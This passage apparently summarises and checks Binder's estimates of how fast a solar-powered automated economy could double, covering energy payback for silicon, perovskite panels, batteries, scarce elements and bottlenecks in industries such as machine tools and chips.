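- **Silicon switches.** The converters contain silicon devices that Binder counts at 66 MJ/kg, less than the 92 MJ/kg that typical plants use for metallurgical silicon. Crystal for chips takes roughly 600 MJ/kg, which would add about another day.
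- **Silicon's floor.** Binder gives these devices a floor of 8 MJ/kg, but splitting quartz alone takes 30.5 MJ/kg. The devices are so light that correcting this adds only an hour to the floor payback time of 3.4 days.

Correcting for steel and silicon switches would raise T to about 13 days and the doubling time to about 14 days, not counting the extra energy for steel in the factories.

Perovskite panels are a more obvious weakness. They break down in moisture and sunlight, and the two-layer form that Binder needs is not yet in large-scale use. The design assumes that they last a year outdoors. But panels account for only 1.8 days of the payback time, and at this growth rate, replacing them every month would add only about half a day, not counting the work of laying new ones. Low efficiency would be a bigger problem, since halving the assumed 25% would double the area of film needed and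 add about 1.8 days.

The battery's catalyst is also unproven, because tests have run for only hundreds of hours and the batteries have to last a year. Binder estimates that simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

Scarce elements would soon become a problem. Binder calculates that a 100 TW system would need more cesium and iodine than known reserves contain. An industry that started at 18 TW, roughly the world's present energy use, and doubled every 13 days would reach 100 TW in about a month. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder thinks that panels without cesium should be possible.

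### Whether other industries could keep up

The 13-day figure accounts only for the limit set by energy. In Binder's input-output tables, today's machine tool industry has a payback time of 29 days, which by itself prevents the economy from doubling in less than 20 days. Today's industries together could double no faster than every 5.5 months, even if energy were free. Most of the solar design's speed would therefore go unused unless engineers also redesigned the industries that make machines.

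Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but that vehicles, robots and chips could. Their supply chains are longer, and their limits are harder to calculate from physics. Chips have attracted the most concern because their factories are complex and their equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of all the equipment an economy needs, so the economy could start building chip factories earlier and build more of them. That works only if suppliers can expand as quickly, which can't be checked with the input-output tables because they combine many products in each industry.

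Binder also answers more general objections to fast growth. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That would leave more than four years to automate the remaining tasks if the economy doubled once a year, but only eight weeks if it doubled every 13 days, so the argument is much weaker for the fast solar design.

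The transition from today's economy would also take time. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AI can do all human work, and another two years to double again. Today's factories mostly make consumer goods, and the machine tools needed to build robots are in short supply.
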